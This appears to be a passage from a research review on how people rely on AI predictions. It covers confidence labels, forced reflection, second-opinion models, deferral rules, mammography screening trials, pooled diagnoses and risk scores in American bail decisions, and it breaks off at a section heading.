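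The 20-point gain is probably larger than an ordinary calibrated score would produce. In the calibrated cases, the label showed whether the advice was right, whereas a real calibrated model that is 80% confident is still wrong one time in five. Participants also saw calibrated and miscalibrated cases mixed together, and the label correctly indicated whether the advice was right in only eight of the 15 cases labelled high or low, so they had no good reason to follow it, but they did. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the difference may come from the puzzles.

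It is less clear how much genuine confidence scores help. Bansal and colleagues showed a score to everyone who saw the model's prediction, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the prediction.

### How a language model words its answer

Chatbots seldom show a confidence score, so people judge the model's confidence from its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the model's own probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to each answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether the answer it had just proposed was true, and used the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

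Participants overestimated the models' accuracy and were worse than the models' own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' prose therefore left out useful information about the models' uncertainty. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

The researchers then had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's probability, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Users don't need to see any numbers with this approach, but developers need a probability reliable enough to base the wording on.

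The size of the overestimate depends on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the three models answered only 50%, 55% and 63% correctly. Participants who expected a chatbot to do better may have had good reason, given how it performs on ordinary questions. The finding about length is harder to explain this way, because the answers were no better when the explanations were longer.

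### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision so that people think about it. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with an AI adviser. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

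The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. The simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. For comparison, some people worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
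|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection helped people catch the AI's errors, but on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on the many right suggestions nearly cancelled a large gain on the few wrong ones. Given that ratio, the averages imply that people accepted about 72% of the right suggestions when they saw them at once and about 67% under forced reflection. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would have raised overall accuracy more.

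On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the fall in accepted errors (from 30% to 26%) could be due to chance. The three versions did not clearly differ. Among people who saw the suggestion immediately, those who were also shown the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than those who were not.

This experiment gives mixed support to the claim it is often cited for, that users dislike whatever makes them careful. Participants rated the systems that forced reflection as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but no more mentally demanding. They trusted and liked these systems slightly less, though both differences could be due to chance. The clearer evidence is correlational. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, but they may have liked it because they had not noticed its errors.

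Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy demanding thought, which they measured with a questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of right answers on the stricter measure from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such thought most. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the difference in benefit may come from the harder part of the task.

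### Second opinions and the quiz teams

A second adviser can show people where to look for errors. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of questions and be right on 94% of those. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so those cases most need a person's attention. If the models learned from the same data and share their mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

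In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched people use two AI advisers in competitive quizzes. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose AI partners for its matches from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the team agreed on an answer, saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of its two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The question writers had tried to challenge both people and AI.

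The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time. The teams' final answers beat both figures, which is evidence of complementarity, meaning that people and AIs did better together than either did alone.

When teams started with a wrong answer and an AI offered the right one, they failed to switch 3.9% of the time. When they started with the right answer, they were misled 1.7% of the time. These rates look very low compared with those in other experiments, partly because most cases were easy to decide. Teams were often unsure of their first answer, and they then failed to switch to the right one only 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% when they were confident in a wrong answer. At least one of the two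 AIs also usually backed a team's right answer. In the 62 cases where neither did, the team gave up its right answer 12.9% of the time.

The second AI helped most when it agreed with the first. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed. But a second opinion can also confirm a mistake. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the team kept its wrong answer in 64.5% of them. The team may have counted two votes against one, treating the AI's agreement as independent evidence. But if the question was written to mislead, it may have led both the team and the AI to the same mistake.

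When the two AIs disagreed, comparing their confidence scores was a poor way to choose between them. Asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different developers had built the AIs, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from the other. Teams seldom chose by score, and those that did were right only about half the time. Teams that used their own knowledge were right about nine times in ten.

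### The cues people trusted

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose the AI's answer.

| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shows understanding of the question | The AI was right | 76% |
| Reasons coherently | The AI was right | 72% |
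| Contains quotation marks | The team chose it | 70% |
| Resembles the question in meaning | The team chose it | 66% |
| Shares words with the question | The team chose it | 63% |

The explanation features associated with being chosen were only weakly associated with a right answer. Citing specific clues from the question as evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both. Explanations that did this made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. This fits the maze experiments, because a player can quickly check a cited clue against the question.

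The comparison may be unfair to the players. A language model rated each explanation for coherence and understanding of the question, and may have given higher ratings to answers it recognised as right. The researchers also did not vary the explanations at random, so an AI that cited clues may have been more convincing for other reasons.

Teams did get better with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which the team picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

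In another part of the game, the AIs could answer on the team's behalf, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could not see an answer in advance, so they had to decide whether to keep delegating to an AI or mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. Those eight gained 79% of what they would have gained with perfect foresight. They usually muted an AI too late, after it had lost them points. These figures are estimates, because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly in the AI's place.

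### A mixed record

Of the 22 experiments in their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. They list forced reflection and second opinions among the methods that helped. Explanations based on examples or on features of the case had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. Most of the negative entries are circumstances, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the AI, rather than methods for improving reliance. The count gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, so it is a rough guide to what works.

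The more successful remedies widened the gap between how often people accepted right predictions and how often they accepted wrong ones. In the meal experiment, that gap grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious lowers both acceptance rates. If a model is right 80% of the time and a warning makes people reject an extra tenth of its right predictions and an extra tenth of its wrong ones, they lose eight right answers in every 100 cases and gain at most two.

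## Should the person see the prediction, or should cases be divided?

With explanations, confidence scores and forced reflection, a person still decides every case after seeing the model's prediction. An organisation could instead let the model decide some cases alone and give the rest to people, or it could collect separate answers from the model and a person and combine them with a formula.

### People with AI against the better of the two

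In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and supplied 370 results. The researchers compared these results using Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as Cohen's d.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, there was no complementarity. The second comparison came out differently for different tasks and abilities:

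| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 |
| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 |
| People more accurate than AI | 0.46 |

The gain in creating content could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, and it concerns work such as writing and drawing rather than prediction. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a larger difference. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People's accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI on the reviews, and from 81% to 90% on the birds.

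If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). Both tasks left room for people using the AI to do better than either alone, but they did so only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to believe the AI. The design of the experiments may also have favored these people, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Someone who can't tell whether to believe the AI will often keep their own answer, which is the better choice only if they are more accurate than the AI.

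The average is a poor guide to any particular system, because nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. The comparison is also demanding, since an employer may not know in advance whether its staff or its model will be more accurate. The experiments predate the language models of the past three years. Combining people and AI did worst in experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone, and more workplaces will resemble those experiments as models overtake people at more tasks.

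Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide very little evidence about whether dividing the work is better.

### Deferral rules

A deferral rule assigns each case to the model or to a person. The simplest principle is to give the model a case when its expected accuracy on cases of that kind is higher than the person's. Suppose a hospital has 100 X-rays, 20 of them from patients with pacemakers:

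| | 80 ordinary X-rays | 20 with pacemakers | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% right | 60% right | 76 + 12 = 88 |
| Radiologist | 85% right | 80% right | 68 + 16 = 84 |
| Model takes ordinary cases, radiologist takes pacemakers | 95% right | 80% right | 76 + 16 = 92 |

Dividing the cases beats both, and the radiologist reads 20 X-rays instead of 100. She does not have to judge whether a prediction is right, because she never sees one.

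In rejection learning, an older approach to dividing cases, the system passes a case to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) point out in *Predict Responsibly* that this rule does not account for how accurate or biased that person is. If a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, passing those cases to the doctor would lead to more mistakes. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

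Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the system to minimise the errors of the whole arrangement:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss],

where s is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides. Rejection learning replaces the person's loss with a constant, so the two methods agree only if the person is equally good at every kind of case.

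Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for when all errors are equally bad. Under this rule, the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's top prediction. They also show how to train the model and the rule together by adding "defer" to the list of classes. Training always rewards the correct class, and it rewards "defer" only on cases the expert got right.

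With enough data, each class ends up with a score of

probability of the class / (1 + expert's chance of being right),

and "defer" gets the expert's chance of being right divided by the same number. Suppose the probability of disease is 70% and the expert is right about such cases 80% of the time. The scores are then 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for "disease", 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for "no disease" and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer", so the case goes to the expert.

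Training the two together matters most when the model is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of patients and a model that can only separate sick from healthy patients with a single straight line. A model trained alone on both groups fits neither. If an expert already classifies the larger group perfectly, the model should ignore that group and learn the smaller one.

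Both formulations assume that people decide a case in the same way whether or not a model has passed it to them. Madras and colleagues treat the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and Sontag treat the expert's answers as random draws that depend only on the case. This lets developers learn a rule from old records of people's decisions. But people made those decisions without knowing that a model had sorted their cases. (A rule can also go out of date for the same reasons as a model, if the population changes.)

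### How people react when a model defers

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested how telling people about an AI's deferral and prediction affects their accuracy. Participants judged whether each of 80 wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. A deferral rule had selected all 80 for human review. Beside each photograph, participants saw a message with the AI's decision to defer, its prediction, both, or neither. They were most accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

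People may have looked harder when they were told that the AI had deferred to them. The harm from seeing the prediction is less surprising, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of photographs that the AI got right and wrong, so its predictions on them were no better than chance.

A later experiment with clinicians found a cost to deferral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases, all of whom had acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Clinicians first treated three patients without AI. They then treated six more, either with all the AI's predictions or with a version that hid its wrong ones and displayed "the model defers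 to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions for which the second version hid the prediction:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped them from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though all had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn clinicians' attention to the other conditions. The share of untreated patients rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support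 tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to establish that the two groups differed.

Everyone treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. The experiment also favored deferral because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

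### A curve that predicts how people will respond

If people change their behaviour based on what a system shows them, a designer needs to measure that change before choosing a rule. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring it with a single curve, V(x), which is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated probability of x. For example, if the AI gives a 90% probability that a statement is true, V(0.9) is people's accuracy on such statements after seeing "90%".

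The alternative is to let the AI decide. Calling a statement true when x is above 50%, and false otherwise, gives an expected accuracy of max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. The rule is therefore to automate a case when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

A person who applied Bayes' rule correctly would never be less accurate than the AI alone, because they could always copy its prediction. Leaving aside the cost of people's time, automation can improve accuracy only because people make poor use of the information they see.

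To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 Americans check 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and 65% were true. For each statement, participants saw a probability derived from GPT-4o, a language model without internet access. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a $20 prize.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time. Copying the AI would have given 73.3%, which makes it look as if they added nothing and lost nothing. In fact they did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

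| Probability shown | People's accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy of copying the AI | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | Automate |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Ask a person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Ask a person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | Automate |

People did better than the AI when it gave a statement between a 33% and 69% chance of being true. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance.

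The curve can predict the results of untried arrangements only if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. They must do equally well with "70%" whether the AI's own estimate was 70% for every such statement, or 50% for half of them and 90% for the rest. If so, the curve also predicts the effect of a vaguer message, which replaces several precise probabilities with their average. When the curve bends upwards, as this one did, the average accuracy at two different probabilities is at least as high as the accuracy at their midpoint, so showing people the midpoint instead doesn't improve accuracy. Dell'Acqua's idea that a less precise AI can keep people alert would require a curve that bends downwards somewhere.

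### Five policies compared

The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of several policies, then tested five of them on new participants, who each judged 40 statements. When participants did not see the AI's probability for a statement, they learned only what share of the statements in their set were true.

| Policy | Expected from the first stage | Measured in the second |
|---|---|---|
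| AI decides when confident; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over showing people every prediction. People were still useful, since the best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points. But showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI's estimates for those statements were all fairly close to 50%, so they gave people little information.

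Dividing the statements also saved time. Participants who saw every prediction and decided every case spent about 45 seconds per statement. With automated statements counted as zero, the average was 20 seconds under the first policy in the table and 16 under the second. The second policy was about as accurate as any other and took the least human time. Where law or custom requires a person to decide every case, the AI's predictions are still worth showing, and three rough levels worked as well as exact percentages for showing them.

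All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured result. The largest error was for people working without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. People's accuracy therefore depended on more than the probability they saw, contrary to the method's assumption, but the error was small.

### Overconfidence and distrust

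People who saw a confident prediction did worse than they would have by copying it, so they gave it too little weight relative to their own opinion. They might have distrusted the AI or been overconfident in their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky separated these explanations by comparing participants who saw the AI's probabilities with participants who did not, which let them estimate what people believed before taking the AI into account.

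Overconfidence was the main cause. Correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 of the 2.2 percentage points available from perfect use of Bayes' rule, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. People's answers also showed this overconfidence, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

The chest X-ray experiment, by some of the same researchers, found the opposite cause. Its formula gives a weight of 1 to evidence that a person uses correctly:

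| | Weight on the AI's prediction | Weight on own information |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Both groups favoured their own information over the AI's. The radiologists gave their own information about the right weight and gave the AI's too little. The fact-checkers weighted the AI's information nearly correctly but gave their own too much. Evidence that the AI is accurate might help the radiologists, while the fact-checkers would benefit more from learning how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

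Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. The fact-checkers, for instance, learned the right answer after every statement, and the radiologists did not. The radiologists also examined the same image as their AI, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and their AI could not. The fact-checkers' unaided estimates correlated only weakly with the AI's among false statements (0.20) and among true ones (0.13). They therefore had less overlapping evidence to count twice, which may be why seeing the predictions helped them but not the radiologists.

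### What happens when the model improves

Because V(x) describes people and not the AI, the researchers could estimate how the best division of work would change with a better model. They took GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, gave it web search, and had it rate 5,000 of the statements. They then applied the curve they had measured in 2024:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
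| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the older model, giving people the final say on every statement was slightly better than leaving them out. With the newer model, it is more than three percentage points worse, because people fail to copy an AI that is usually right. The best division still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but it beats full automation by less than half a point. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range in which people do better than the AI, so asking a person gains very little, probably too little for an employer to pay for their time.

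These are calculations, since nobody has shown GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions to participants, and they may overstate how much people would contribute. When GPT-4o supplied the predictions, people could look things up and the AI could not. A model with web search can find the same pages, so people would have less to add at any given probability. The database also contains mistakes. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and attributed 12 of the disagreements to a wrong or ambiguous official answer and eight to the model. If that sample is typical, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%.

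Fact-checking from Wikipedia is also a task for which nearly all the relevant information is online. A doctor who has examined the patient may keep an advantage over a model for longer.

### Sorting mammograms by score

The largest clinical test of dividing work by a model's score is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial in which two radiologists read each high-scoring mammogram and one read each of the rest. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. European guidelines recommend two readers for every mammogram, but radiologists are scarce and very few of the women have cancer. The software gave its top score of 10 to about a tenth of mammograms, and in earlier studies that tenth had contained 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, so a second reader is most likely to find something in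 that group.

MASAI combined sorting with advice and did not let the model decide any case alone. Radiologists saw the score for every mammogram, and the software marked suspicious spots on those scoring 8 or above. They read each image without the marks first. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were told to call the woman back unless the alarm was obviously false. The trial measured the combined effect of these measures, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting.

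Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 44.3% fewer readings in the group with AI than in the group without (46,345 versus 83,231). The final results cover almost 106,000 women and focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 1.76 in the group without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

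The trial showed, as intended, that the new method did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The results therefore support halving the work without much loss of safety, but they do not establish that the method prevents interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% needs to be interpreted carefully as evidence of benefit, because about two thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives a sensitivity of 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 5.0/(5.0 + 1.76), or 74%, without. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity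 would still have risen to 78%.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between that screening and the next. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. The position paper treats the extra cancers as a real benefit because most were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide better evidence because it could show whether later screenings find correspondingly fewer cancers.

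### Pooling separate answers

People and a model can also answer every case separately, and a formula can then combine their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 responses from physicians, each a diagnosis or a ranked list of several. They also asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most probable diagnoses.

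The formula scores each diagnosis on a list as 1 divided by its rank, multiplies that by a weight for the past accuracy of the list's source, and adds up each diagnosis's scores across the lists. Suppose a physician lists a lung clot first and pneumonia second, a model lists heart failure first and a lung clot second, and both have a weight of 1. The clot scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, heart failure scores 1 and pneumonia scores 0.5, so the clot ranks first. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the formula on the rest.

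Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Groups of several physicians and models did better still. Combining them helped because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had included it in 30% to 38% of those cases. The models were more likely to agree with one another than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a physician can add correct diagnoses that another model may not.

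This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that people with AI do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, because nearly all the systems in that meta-analysis gave people advice. Advice differs from pooling in two ways. A physician who has seen the model's answer may repeat its mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The physician also has to decide how much weight to give the advice, which people do badly, whereas the formula bases its weights on past accuracy. In the chest X-ray experiment, too, a formula made better use of the AI's predictions than the radiologists did.

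Agreement between a physician and a model is stronger evidence when they reach their diagnoses independently. Suppose each names the right disease half the time, independently of the other, and when both are wrong they name the same wrong disease one time in 20. They agree on the right disease in 25% of cases and on a wrong one in 1.25%, so a diagnosis they agree on is right 95% of the time. If the physician had copied the model, they would always agree and be right only half the time. Agreement is also informative here because there are many possible wrong diagnoses. On a yes-or-no question, two sources that are both wrong always agree, so pooling their answers helps less.

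Pooling helps only to the extent that people have information the model doesn't. In the fact-checking experiment, a formula that combined participants' stated probabilities with the AI's reached 75.3%, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the statements. The participants had already seen the AI's probability, so their answers were not independent of it, but the result suggests that they had little to add where the AI was confident.

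The medical gains may also be smaller in practice. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably miss fewer diagnoses that a physician could add. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value, which may exclude both routine and very rare ones. Zöller and colleagues consider their gains an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. They have not tested having a physician make the final diagnosis after seeing the pooled list, which would then serve as advice.

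*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with real patients in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This keeps the readings independent, but it saves no work because two people still read every image.

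Zöller and colleagues mention a cheaper method, in which a physician and the models diagnose each case separately and a second physician sees it only if they disagree. If the physician and the models agreed on 60 of 100 cases, the hospital would need 140 physician readings, instead of 200 with two physicians per case. The first physician would have to answer before seeing the models' diagnosis, or their agreement would no longer be a reason to skip the second physician.

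## What do courts, agencies and employers do with predictions, and what does the law require?

Courts, child-welfare agencies and employers usually show the prediction to an official, who then decides. They rarely divide cases between people and a model, or use a formula to combine a person's answer with the model's. Researchers have studied the effects of showing officials predictions most closely in American bail hearings, where judges often decide within minutes. A judge can release the defendant, order jail, or set money bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to leave jail.

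Many scores that judges see come from simple formulas. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record. Its developers derived the points from 750,000 past cases (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

### Kentucky's fading reform

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 the state began requiring judges to consider the scores, and recommended that they set no money bail for anyone with a low or moderate score. The share of people whom judges released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reports. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the change, said that judges "were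 going back to their prior ways."

The reform had a smaller effect on who left jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%, and would have risen 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations. The rise was probably smaller than the 13-point change in money bail because many people whom the reform spared money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

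Albright also found that judges overrode a lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, but there was also a gap among defendants who came before the same judge. Defendants with the same score can differ in ways the formula doesn't measure, so the comparison can't prove that race was the reason. It does show that checking a formula for bias is not enough when officials choose which of its recommendations to follow.

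### How few judges beat the algorithm

An override is a decision against a model's recommendation. Judges could have good reasons for overrides, since seeing the defendant may give them information the formula lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges' overrides made decisions more accurate. They used records from a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to give judges a pretrial risk score.

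A lenient judge releases more people, so more of them will miss court or commit crimes, even if the judge has excellent judgement. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 70 with the lowest scores, and only 11 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides led to three extra failures. A judge who overrides only to release more people, and otherwise follows the order of the scores, would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

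The selective labels problem arises again, because nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. As in Kleinberg's study, cases reach judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges released. Several estimation methods gave similar results.

On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) notes that the sample contained 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people. They are enough to show that some judges can improve on the algorithm, but too few to say much about what such judges have in common.

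### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Angelova and colleagues had to use judges' past decisions to estimate what the algorithm would have achieved. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, directly compared decisions made with and without the PSA. Court commissioners, who decide on bail there, saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings. They were free to ignore it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

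The PSA scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed set of rules turns the three scores into one recommendation, which is either cash bail or a signature bond, meaning release without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The longer 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts behind this table:

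| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail in all | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation made commissioners agree with it slightly more often, but they set cash bail for about the same share of people.

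To find out whether the decisions got better, the researchers looked at two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But random assignment makes the two halves of the trial alike, so the share of people who would not commit a new crime if released should be the same in both.

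Suppose that commissioners without the PSA release 75 of every 100 people, of whom 55 stay out of trouble and 20 do not. With the PSA they also release 75, of whom 57 stay out of trouble and 18 do not. Two more harmless people go free, so two fewer face cash bail unnecessarily. Two fewer releases also end in trouble, which makes four fewer errors in every 100 cases, even though nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved.

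In the real data, showing commissioners the PSA made no clear difference to either kind of error or to their total. The same was true of missed court dates and violent crime. In an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) found what they called only suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for men with high scores.

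### The algorithm without the commissioner

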